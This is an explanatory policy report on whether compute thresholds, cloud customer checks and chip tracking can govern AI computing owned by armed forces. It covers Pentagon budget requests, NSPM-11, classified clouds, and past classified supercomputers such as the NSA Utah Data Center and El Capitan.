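# Can compute-based AI governance reach computing owned by armed forces?

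## What is compute-based governance, and when is computing military-owned?

Compute-based governance regulates artificial intelligence through the hardware that AI models need. "Compute" means processing work, or the chips and data centers that do it. Developers need it to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers using huge quantities of data, and then to run the finished model, which is called inference. In the 2020s governments began to attach legal duties to large training runs, propose identity checks on cloud customers and restrict exports of advanced chips. They designed these measures mostly for private developers and commercial clouds. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are now acquiring their own AI computing, often on closed sites, and it is far from clear how many of these measures work there.

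### Why regulators chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute-based governance. It compares compute with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Anyone who obtains a published algorithm can easily copy it, and nobody can take it back. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object whose capacity only one party can use at a given moment, and whoever holds it can exclude everyone else. Large clusters of chips are easy to notice because they fill industrial buildings and draw tens of megawatts. They are also easy to measure because an inspector can count the chips and look up their rated speed.

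The supply chain is also concentrated, because few companies can design or make these chips. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI, publishes a data set called *AI Chip Sales*. It covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could therefore reach most of the hardware through fewer than a dozen companies. The burden on everyone else would be small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few firms can carry out a training run at the frontier, and that each does so only once or twice a year.

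Compute is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first and largest phase of training took 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement from later phases and from data that other models generate, and the rules often count neither. Algorithms have also improved. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, says that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these are among the most capable in the industry. California's law begins to apply at 10^26 operations. Anthropic had already suggested in June cutting the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its present level.

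One response is to measure the models themselves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories set common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a score of how well a raw model predicts text, and publishes Anthropic's own curve. This score may well track ability better than a count of operations, but outsiders can see it only if the laboratory publishes it. An outsider may be able to estimate how many chips a building holds without the owner's help, but cannot estimate the score of an unseen model that way. Compute therefore keeps much of its appeal as a measure for secret programs, even as it becomes less precise.

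Sastry and colleagues warn that governing compute will probably not catch dangerous systems that need little of it, such as specialized AI for military use. The discussion below covers large general models, for which a state needs a great many chips.

### The three tools

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main thresholds now in law: 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California. Thresholds are attractive in large part because developers can estimate the figure before training, when there is no model to test. Exceeding a threshold does not prove that a model is dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that thresholds, if governments use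 them at all, may work best as an easily applied first filter to identify developers who deserve closer scrutiny.

Customer checks require a cloud provider to identify its customers and to record or report certain uses. They are known as "know your customer" rules, after similar rules for banks. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that a provider could probably use billing records and basic technical data, most of which it already has, to tell a large training run from ordinary use and work out how much compute the run consumed. The provider could also refuse service. It could not learn what data went into the training without access to the customer's code and files.

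Chip tracking covers any method of knowing where AI chips are and who holds them. Simple methods include sales records and customs declarations, and Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips. More ambitious schemes would have the chip send a signal that could be used to work out its location. Unlike the other two tools, tracking follows the chip itself, so in principle it does not matter whether a company or an army holds it. In practice, someone has to keep updating the record after the first sale.

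### How many chips a large run needs

The quantity in a threshold follows from the hardware by simple multiplication:

Training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × time in seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that the training run achieves. Chips spend a good deal of time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, puts the usual range for language models at 20–60% and the length of a leading training run at two to four months. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed close to 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers.

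A run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days at 40% utilization needs roughly 29,000 chips. Each chip does 0.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 over the 8.64 million seconds of the run. At 20% utilization the run would need 58,000 chips, and at 60% it would need 19,000. Erben and colleagues report that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. As a check, the same method gives 67 days for that run at 40% utilization, which is within the usual range.

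The H100 is no longer current. NVIDIA now sells the Rubin, with a listed peak of 4 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit numbers, which are coarser and faster to process. The same 100-day run at the same utilization then looks like this:

| Chip and number format | Chips for 10^26 operations | Chips for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | about 29,000 | about 2,900 |
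| Rubin, 16-bit | about 7,200 | about 720 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | about 1,650 | about 165 |

The bottom row is probably optimistic, since not every developer can train stably in 8-bit numbers and utilization may fall as chips get faster. Even so, the run that once needed 29,000 chips now fits in about 100 racks of 72 Rubin chips, or 23 racks in the favorable case. A ministry willing to wait a full year could do the 16-bit run on only about 2,000 Rubins. Erben and colleagues think runs longer than a year are unlikely, but their reasons are largely commercial and might not apply to a state program.

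Those numbers are also small beside the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The 29,000 in the example come to about 0.2% of that, well inside the error of any estimate built from public sources. (The electricity such a run needs is a separate matter, and for an outside observer it may be the better clue.)

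A second way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of a model's active parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) by the number of pieces of text in its training data, and then by six. For Llama 3.1, this comes within about 6% of a detailed calculation. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators compare the results of the two methods. They can do this when the developer hands over its records, but an outsider looking at a closed site has only the hardware formula and must guess at utilization and time. The formula then gives an upper limit on what the site could have trained, but no evidence that anyone trained it.

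The formula also barely covers running a finished model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy may need only a few dozen chips. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian control over military AI could fail, observes that most compute governance focuses on development. In the military case, the study gives equal weight to inference and operations. A force that buys a trained model from a company and runs it on its own machines may never come near a training threshold.

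### Four forms of military computing

Military-owned computing, strictly defined, means data centers and chips that belong to a defense ministry, an armed service, or a state nuclear-weapons or intelligence body. Real arrangements are harder to classify because one party can own the land, another can own the chips, and a third can employ the staff. Most arrangements take one of four forms, ordered here from most private to most governmental.

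The most private arrangement is a provider's classified cloud, in which a company runs its own computing service inside facilities cleared for secret data and sells the government access to it. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) describes a plan of this kind, which the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced in July 2026 for US intelligence and defense agencies. The companies had not yet signed definitive agreements. In this arrangement, the company operates the machines and knows who its customer is, though secrecy law may forbid it to tell anyone.

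An armed service may lease base land to a company that builds and owns a private data center there. The data center may serve commercial customers, the military or both. Whether it counts as military computing depends on who uses it, which outside observers can't readily tell.

At some government-owned sites, the state owns the building and the machines, while a contractor, either a company or a university consortium, supplies the management and staff. The US nuclear-weapons laboratories work this way. Because the contractor is a private organization acting on the government's behalf, a duty written for "developers" or "providers" may or may not apply to it.

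In the last form, government both owns and runs the site. The Pentagon's current building plans lean towards public ownership. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* quotes an official who calls them an investment in "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". That phrase doesn't specify who would operate the sites, so they could take either of the two government-owned forms.

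Two kinds of isolation recur across all four. A SCIF, or Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, is a US site accredited for the most closely held intelligence. It may be one sealed room, but the Pentagon's budget request refers to whole data centers with this accreditation. Only people with security clearance can work inside, which shuts out ordinary regulators. An air gap means that a computer network has no connection to the public internet. An air-gapped cluster can still have links to other secret networks, and staff can carry files in and out on physical media, but the cluster cannot send automatic reports to a regulator or chip maker over the internet.

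People use the word "sovereign" in different ways. The military news site Defence Blog, reporting on a $4.2 billion Pentagon budget request for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, takes it to mean computing that the US government owns and controls outright, rather than commercial cloud. CoreWeave and Leidos use it for a commercial cloud in a secure room. Civilian definitions are looser still. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the capability to govern important systems under national law while keeping enough operational autonomy, and allows for "managed interdependence with foreign providers". *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats it as operational control without excessive reliance on outsiders. Neither paper's definition requires the state to own any chips. A "sovereign" label on a contract is therefore poor evidence of who owns the hardware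 or who would answer to a regulator.

### Four assumptions behind the tools

**A private party bears the duty.** Heim and colleagues base the tools on the observation that frontier AI development takes place largely in the private sector. A company is legally separate from the state, can pay a fine, and wants permission to sell, while an armed service differs in all three respects. This assumption seems most likely to hold for the classified cloud and least likely where government does everything itself.

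Customer checks need a provider who stands between the regulator and the person running the model and can see who that person is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with financial regulation, which works through banks, and notes that on-premises compute has no such intermediary. The same gap exists at large AI companies that own data centers. Heim and colleagues would close it by treating a company's internal supply of compute as a sale, but that still assumes the supplier is a company rather than an armed force.

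Chip sales to the largest private buyers can be traced. Epoch AI reconstructs these buyers' holdings from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own capital spending figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* breaks ownership down by the big US cloud companies, the developer xAI and Chinese customers. It has no separate category for defense ministries. They don't publish quarterly accounts for investors, and the recorded buyer may be a contractor.

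**The building can be observed.** Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that frontier-scale data centers use too much power and take up too much space to be hidden. Sastry and colleagues think an owner might put one underground or inside another industrial plant, though in 2024 they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. A developer could also split the work among small clusters. In Rahman's simulation, 34 clusters of 16 chips each, linked by connections no faster than home broadband, reach 10^25 operations with about $31 million of hardware. Reaching 10^26 takes 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion, and the resulting model is only as good as one trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations in a single place. So dispersal is cheap at the lower threshold but wasteful at the higher one, at least with those chips. Finding the building also doesn't reveal what runs inside.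 Sastry and colleagues note that identifying this would require the owner to monitor its own machines and report on them.

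## How are armed forces buying, siting and powering AI computing?

Most public knowledge of military AI computing comes from the United States, where the Pentagon has to ask Congress for money and publishes part of its justification. The Pentagon asked for $46 billion for AI computing for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. Congress does not appear to have granted any of that by early December. Companies are building classified clouds with their own money, and the armed services are leasing base land for private data centers. Private companies may therefore own much of the computing that American forces use over the next few years.

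### The $46 billion request

News reports on the request gave two figures that are hard to square. DefenseScoop reported $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned data centers, while Defence Blog reported $4.2 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure. Both are parts of one program. Three lines stand under the heading of sovereign AI infrastructure in the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). ("Department of War" has been a second name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.)

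| Line | Who spends it | Type of money | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | Office of the Secretary | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
| Sovereign AI equipment | Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| Sovereign AI operations | Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
| Total | | | $46.0 billion |

The line items in the overview assign the $4.2 billion to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's shared networks. Defence Blog, working from the procurement tables, could not tell which agency would spend the money.

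Another figure, $30.5 billion, combines the AI Arsenal with $1 billion for a new National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in factories, energy and logistics. DefenseScoop described the fund as part of the AI Arsenal money, but the Department of War's *Procurement, Defense-Wide* (2026) lists the two separately. Sources also use the name for different amounts. *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, applies "sovereign AI arsenal" to the whole $46 billion and describes it as a multi-year investment.

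The $29.5 billion would pay for hardened data centers with SCIF accreditation, which the Pentagon wants to build at several sites at once, and for the first chips and AI supercomputers to go in them. The Pentagon complains that it now owns scattered clusters of chips that different offices bought separately. Its description of the new program does not specify the sites, the number of chips or a completion date.

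It would also be a very large increase for this budget line, which covers many unrelated purchases and received $474 million in fiscal 2025. The Pentagon's projections for the line from 2028 to 2031 total about $1.2 billion. AI chips need replacing after a few years, and that would not be enough to buy a second generation of them. The Pentagon either expects to find the money elsewhere or has not yet budgeted for it.

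The plan also includes less government ownership than the word "sovereign" implies. The Department of War describes a "hybrid" design with a government-owned backbone, but it also plans to invest in some facilities that contractors would own and operate. The published figures do not show how the $46 billion is split between government-owned and contractor-owned facilities.

Under the plan, the Pentagon also wants regional computing centers inside and outside the continental United States, some next to the combatant commands that direct its forces in each part of the world. These would support "a strategic training core", which suggests that the Pentagon intends to train or retrain models itself as well as run models it buys. It also wants computing in shipping containers for use in the field. A container is far too small for a frontier training run but could run a finished model, and outsiders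 would have little hope of counting such machines from a distance.

The Pentagon's request also includes smaller amounts for AI, including $500 million for projects meant to show quick results and $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", the details of which are classified. Some of that money might also buy computing.

### What Congress had granted by December 2026

Congress normally funds the armed forces through annual appropriations, known as discretionary spending. The Pentagon instead requested all $46 billion for the AI Arsenal as mandatory spending through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. Under this plan, the program gets no money if no reconciliation bill passes.

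According to the Congressional Research Service, Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said in April that the department wanted mandatory money to fund one-time increases and to have more flexibility over when to commit the funds. Data centers are only partly a one-time expense, because running them costs money for years after they open.

The plan ran into trouble early. In June, Senate appropriators played down the chances of another defense reconciliation bill, according to *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026). In July, Adam Lackey made the same point about leading Republican appropriators in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026). Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and was arguing for more money for such software, but his account of the appropriators agrees with Novelly's. Around August, the Congressional Research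 Service noted that Congress had passed neither the annual defense authorization act nor the defense appropriations act.

The Senate's spending bill was still a draft in mid-November. The text of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is dated November 15 and marked for the committee's use in preparing to vote. The committee preserved part of the mandatory request by moving nearly $69 billion into the ordinary discretionary bill, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*.

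At most about $13 billion of that can have gone to AI computing, less than half of the AI Arsenal request. The summary lists $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter, and the remainder has to cover every other program that the committee moved. The committee might still fund a smaller version of AI Arsenal, and a final law could differ from the draft.

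When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends the previous year's annual funding. That would not help the two procurement lines for AI computing, which had no earlier funding to extend. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also points out that programs that depend on reconciliation get no such extension. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only 50% of the money from the previous reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. Even if Congress approved the $46 billion late, few chips would probably be installed during fiscal 2027.

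In June, the White House also asked for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, mostly because of the war with Iran. According to Lackey, the closest item to AI funding in the request is $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what that would buy.

### Classified clouds and the spy agencies' chips

The White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies, according to current and former officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The public knows of the request only because officials talked to reporters. The agencies had too few chips on their classified networks to fully install and test the latest AI models. The Next Web reports that the money would go to specialized federal data centers built for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. White House approval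 is only the first step, and it isn't clear whether any of the $9 billion overlaps with the Pentagon's $46 billion.

For now, classified clouds supply much of the computing that would otherwise require government-owned sites. The Pentagon buys cloud services mainly through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a set of contracts it signed in December 2022 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies compete for orders at every level of classification, up to a combined limit of $9 billion. Actual orders may total less, and they can include ordinary storage and office software as well as AI. The CIA signed a separate set of cloud contracts with five companies in 2020.

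The companies also build ahead of orders. In November 2025 Amazon Web Services announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The plans would add almost 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top-secret, secret and less restricted government clouds, with construction starting in 2026. If Amazon carries this out, its computing for the government will exceed what the AI Arsenal request is likely to buy. The smaller plan by CoreWeave and Leidos follows the same model.

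Amazon is publicly traded and buys chips under its own name, so adding up its purchases would give a fair idea of how many it has in total. The military share would remain almost unknown, because the same chips can serve different agencies at different times and Amazon's public accounts do not break down classified use.

### How many megawatts $29.5 billion buys

Developers usually describe an AI data center by the electrical power it can draw, so dividing the budget request by a rough price per gigawatt gives the size of data center it could buy. Amazon's plan costs about $38 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's Stargate program, which planned 10 gigawatts for $500 billion, costs $50 billion per gigawatt. The table also includes a higher, assumed figure of $60 billion, because hardened buildings, cleared workers and SCIF accreditation all cost extra.

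| Cost per gigawatt | AI Arsenal ($29.5 billion) | With the $4.2 billion for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| $38 billion | about 780 megawatts | about 890 megawatts |
| $50 billion | about 590 megawatts | about 670 megawatts |
| $60 billion | about 490 megawatts | about 560 megawatts |

The middle estimate for the Pentagon's whole AI Arsenal program, 590 megawatts, is about two-fifths of the planned size of the largest private site, the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that his company's site would grow to 1.5 gigawatts that spring. The Pentagon intends to divide the AI Arsenal among several locations. Five equal sites would each draw a little under 120 megawatts, which is a big industrial load, but many private data centers are that size.

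However, even a fraction of the program would be enough to reach a compute threshold. A 100-day run at California's threshold, as worked out earlier, needs about 100 racks of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If we also assume that each rack needs 250 kilowatts with cooling, the run draws 25 megawatts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the hardware and buildings would cost $1.25 billion, about 4% of the AI Arsenal request. The full 590 megawatts could power around 170,000 Rubin chips, enough for more than twenty such runs at once.

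Congress could therefore cut the program by 90% and still leave the Pentagon with twice the computing needed to pass the threshold. The Pentagon may not want to pass it, though, because it can license commercial models and will probably use most of its chips to run them.

The estimate could be wrong whatever price is assumed, because the Pentagon may not divide the money between chips and facilities in the usual proportions. Chips account for more than half the cost of a typical AI data center, and the request covers only an "initial fleet". If the Pentagon spent more of the money on buildings and power equipment, leaving halls empty for later purchases, the sites could end up with more electrical capacity than the table shows but fewer chips. An observer who measured the power connection would then overestimate the computing inside.

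### Private data centers on base land

US law lets the armed services lease out land they don't currently need. The tenant must pay at least market value, in money or in kind. The Army is using leases for data centers at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases in October 2025. Under arrangements like these, the tenant pays for and owns the building and the chips.

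A tenant on a base could run a classified cloud there by renting a sealed hall to the military, or it could pay its own rent in computing or electricity. At the AI Arsenal sites, by contrast, the government would own the building and the machines from the start, wherever it put them.

Besides rent, the military gets other benefits from such leases, most clearly electricity. A November 2026 solicitation covering nine bases requires any proposed data center to have its own generation and 14 days of backup power. Commercial data centers commonly keep fuel for a day or two. A 100-megawatt center running at full load for 14 days would use 33,600 megawatt-hours. Generating that with diesel would take roughly 2.4 million gallons, enough to fill more than 250 road tankers. A developer is more likely to rely on gas turbines and a pipeline for its main supply, but it still has to guarantee the two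 weeks of backup.

A company that generates its own power doesn't have to wait for the local utility to expand the grid, which can take years, and the base may gain a source of power that works in a blackout. Outside observers can see a private power plant's turbines, fuel lines and cooling equipment, but the utility has less of a record of the site because the site buys less power from the grid.

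*Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reported in June that the House defense spending bill had gained a requirement for scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense authorization bill would require the Pentagon to write a strategy and roadmap for private data centers on military installations. It would also require electrical systems in Pentagon facilities to be able to run in "islanded mode", cut off from the grid, during outages. Neither bill had become law when the Senate began work on its own spending bill in November.

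The published description of the AI Arsenal doesn't mention power. Its data centers would need 500 megawatts or more in total, and the Pentagon may well apply similar terms to its own sites.

### What NSPM-11 orders

On June 5, 2026, President Trump set US policy on buying, siting and powering AI computing for national security in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum applies to the "national security enterprise", which means the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that build or use national security systems.

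Section 4(b) of the memorandum gave the president's science adviser and the budget director 90 days, until September 3, to draw up a computing roadmap with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency. The roadmap should give every part of the enterprise adequate access to advanced computing, and include new high-security AI facilities and a test range for national security uses. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the roadmap. The new facilities depend on funding from Congress, where the budget request is stalled.

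Section 2(c) matters most to private suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system on which US personnel depend, to disable or degrade it, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the test is capability, a company's promise never to switch a system off might not satisfy it if the company could still do so.

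How far this goes depends on how one reads the sentence. The words about knowledge and approval could apply only to the last item, material changes, or to the whole list. If they apply only to material changes, a supplier may not hold a means of disabling the system even if the government knows about it. If they apply to the whole list, the supplier may hold one that the government has approved. The stricter reading is awkward for classified clouds, because the company that runs the machines can physically turn them off. The phrase "contractual clauses" suggests that the White House would accept a legal bar in such cases. Government-owned hardware avoids much of the problem, so the memorandum gives agencies a reason to prefer it. A chip that its maker could disable remotely, one of the ideas behind chip-level controls, would be hard to reconcile with either reading unless the government had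 approved the feature.

Under section 3(b), agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policies in section 2. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency may grant a waiver of up to one year where national security requires the relationship, for instance for urgent operations or testing, and must report the waiver within 30 days to the president's science and national security advisers. One refusal would not seem to count as repeated conduct, but the memorandum sets no minimum number.

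Section 3(c) left the rules on how agencies may use AI to a later governance policy. The budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for sensitive government computers, had 90 days to issue that policy, with reporting requirements. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate. Section 3(d) adds a classified annex on the same schedule, so the published policy will not contain all the rules.

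Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the memorandum's companion framework, which prohibited some uses of AI in national security and required agencies to keep inventories of high-impact uses. NSPM-11 still bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, to censor free speech or to embed ideological bias, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance.

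Under the White House memorandum, agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI first, and may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. They had 120 days, until October 3, to speed up their purchases of the most advanced models from several suppliers. By the same date, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies were to set up partnerships to help willing companies protect their technology. This help may include better physical security at private data centers. The memorandum contains no training threshold and no requirement to report training runs.

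### Other countries

Outside the United States, the public record is mostly single announcements. France has one of the clearest cases of a military-owned system. Its armed forces ministry commissioned a classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the telecoms company Orange, and installed it in 2025 at Mont-Valérien, a fortress just outside Paris. The ministry's own AI agency runs it, and it has no connection to the internet. France has made these details public but has not said which models the machine trains.

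Britain and Germany have both chosen Google, an American company, to supply cloud computing for defence. The British defence ministry signed a £400 million contract with Google in 2025 for a cloud that is cut off from the internet. BWI, the company that runs information technology for the German armed forces, chose a similar Google product the same year. Customers can run these systems in their own buildings, so the hardware may be on military sites while the software comes from a foreign company. The contracts cover general computing, so the number of AI chips can't be reliably estimated from their price.

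An army can also depend on machines in another country. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in Europe. The White House wants no company to have this kind of power over a military customer. The case shows that a private provider can act as a check where no regulator does. Microsoft said it does not look at customers' data, so it had to rely on press reports and its own business records.

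Public evidence about China comes mainly from procurement tenders. Reuters reviewed tenders in January 2024 and found that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export. Tenders don't show the total, because agencies need not publish sensitive ones. The boundary between military and civilian computing is also less clear in China, where the army can draw on state universities and companies. Defence Blog writes that China has invested heavily in computing for military AI but, as is typical of the public debate, gives no sites or amounts.

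There is even less public information about Russia. Governments may know much more about one another than they publish. The White House ordered US intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including chips, servers and data centers, and told the State Department to plan how to share findings with allies. Any good estimates the agencies have of Chinese military computing are probably secret.

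## What do past classified and export-controlled supercomputers show?

Weapons designers and codebreakers owned some of the world's fastest computers long before anyone trained a large AI model. Many of those machines were on closed sites in their owners' own countries, and outsiders learned what they could about them from budgets, utility records and speed rankings. The United States also sold supercomputers abroad on condition that the buyers not use them for weapons work, and then tried to check that they complied. Outsiders usually found out that a machine existed and roughly how large it was, but rarely what it was computing.

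### The Utah Data Center

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the US government, has a large computing site at Camp Williams, a National Guard post in Utah. An unclassified part of the Pentagon's construction budget paid for the building. *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates*, which was public in May 2009, showed that the agency wanted 30 megawatts of "technical load" (power for the computers themselves), with enough infrastructure to expand to 65. Construction began 20 months later.

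The government had to disclose more to hire builders. The Army Corps of Engineers put up a website for contractors, which showed the trade publication Data Center Knowledge that the facility would have 100,000 square feet of floor for computers and 900,000 for support and administration. The plans included an electrical substation, a chiller plant, fuel storage and SCIF accreditation. The NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) describes the facility as the largest Pentagon project in the country at the time. Later changes also appear in contract notices. ConstructConnect, which lists building projects, has a notice for a new NSA building at the same post with a target price of at least $375 million.

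Another clue was the site's cooling water, which a radio report on LAist put at 1.5 million gallons a day. That was probably a design maximum, because evaporating about 600,000 gallons a day would carry off 65 megawatts of heat. Actual water use would be a better guide to how much of the site was running. The city of Bluffdale, which sells the NSA its water, refused on security grounds to give the figures to The Salt Lake Tribune. A state records committee then voted 5–0 to make the city release them, according to the Associated Press' *Utah city ordered to release NSA center water usage numbers* (2015).

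Outsiders still had to guess what the site was used for. William Binney, a former NSA official, thought it could store about 100 years of the world's communications and still have room for codebreaking computers. His estimate relied on an assumed storage capacity; the NSA had published only the site's power and floor space. Much of what the public knows about the agency's surveillance comes from documents from inside its networks that Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked in 2013. Studying the building would not have revealed what they contained.

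A military AI site in the United States would probably leave similar traces if it were funded through the ordinary construction budget and bought its utilities from a city. Those traces would be a limited guide to the site's computing power, because a building's computers can get much faster while its power supply stays the same. With modern hardware, 65 megawatts would run about 260 racks of Nvidia's Rubin chips, enough for two and a half simultaneous 100-day training runs at California's threshold. The NSA could not have come close to that with the equipment of the early 2010s. Replacing the equipment may require some visible work on the cooling system, but it doesn't require a new line in the construction budget.

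### El Capitan and the weapons laboratories

The US nuclear-weapons laboratories have been far more open about their computers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates the behavior of nuclear warheads, which the United States no longer tests by exploding them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, paid for it. *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (Axios, 2025) reports that the machine cost $600 million and that the chief executives of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built it, and AMD, which made its chips, attended the dedication.

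The laboratory first had to upgrade its computing center. According to the NNSA, it raised the center's electrical capacity from 45 to 85 megawatts and more than doubled its cooling. El Capitan itself needs much less power, about 29.7 megawatts, calculated by dividing its speed by its efficiency. Both figures come from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists a speed of 1.809 exaflops, or 1.809 × 10^18 operations per second, and an efficiency of 60.94 × 10^9 operations per second per watt.

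Outsiders have such good figures for El Capitan because Livermore measured it before moving it onto a secret network. The NNSA (2024) announced in November 2024 that El Capitan was the world's fastest computer. *El Capitan System Readiness*, published eight months later by the laboratory's Bertsch and LeGendre (2025), describes preparing it for the classified environment. Livermore also runs Tuolumne, a smaller machine of similar design, for unclassified research, so scientists without clearance can find out what the hardware does well.

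The public knows that El Capitan's general purpose is to maintain the nuclear stockpile. Axios also reports "other unspecified simulations", and Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) mentions wider national security research. Outsiders cannot tell how the laboratory divides the machine's time among these uses.

That matters for AI because El Capitan is fast enough to train a very large model. It reached 16.7 exaflops on a benchmark that uses less precise arithmetic, closer to what AI training needs. At that rate it would complete 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about 69 days. A real training run might be slower, and the laboratory has given no sign of planning one. But this one weapons computer could complete a run at that threshold, and the public figures for the computer's size would not change.

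The openness is also voluntary. The NNSA presumably wants Congress to keep funding it and other nuclear powers to believe that American warheads work. Its suppliers probably want publicity. An armed service training a model for intelligence or cyber operations might have none of these reasons to publish its machine's speed.

### China's military university leaves the rankings

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) belongs to the army, yet it used to compete openly for first place in the TOP500. Its Tianhe-2 supercomputer led the list from 2013 to 2015. The machine stood in a civilian computing center in Guangzhou and drew 17.8 megawatts. A national research program and the provincial and city governments paid for it. In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to NUDT and the centers that ran its machines because it believed they were doing nuclear-weapons work.

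China later stopped entering its fastest systems in the TOP500 ranking. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates the withdrawal to 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* to about 2021, and The Express Tribune (2026) to 2023. The dates may differ because older Chinese machines stayed on the list after new ones stopped appearing. The usual explanation for the withdrawal is fear of further sanctions. According to Tom's Hardware, Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, says Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit results.

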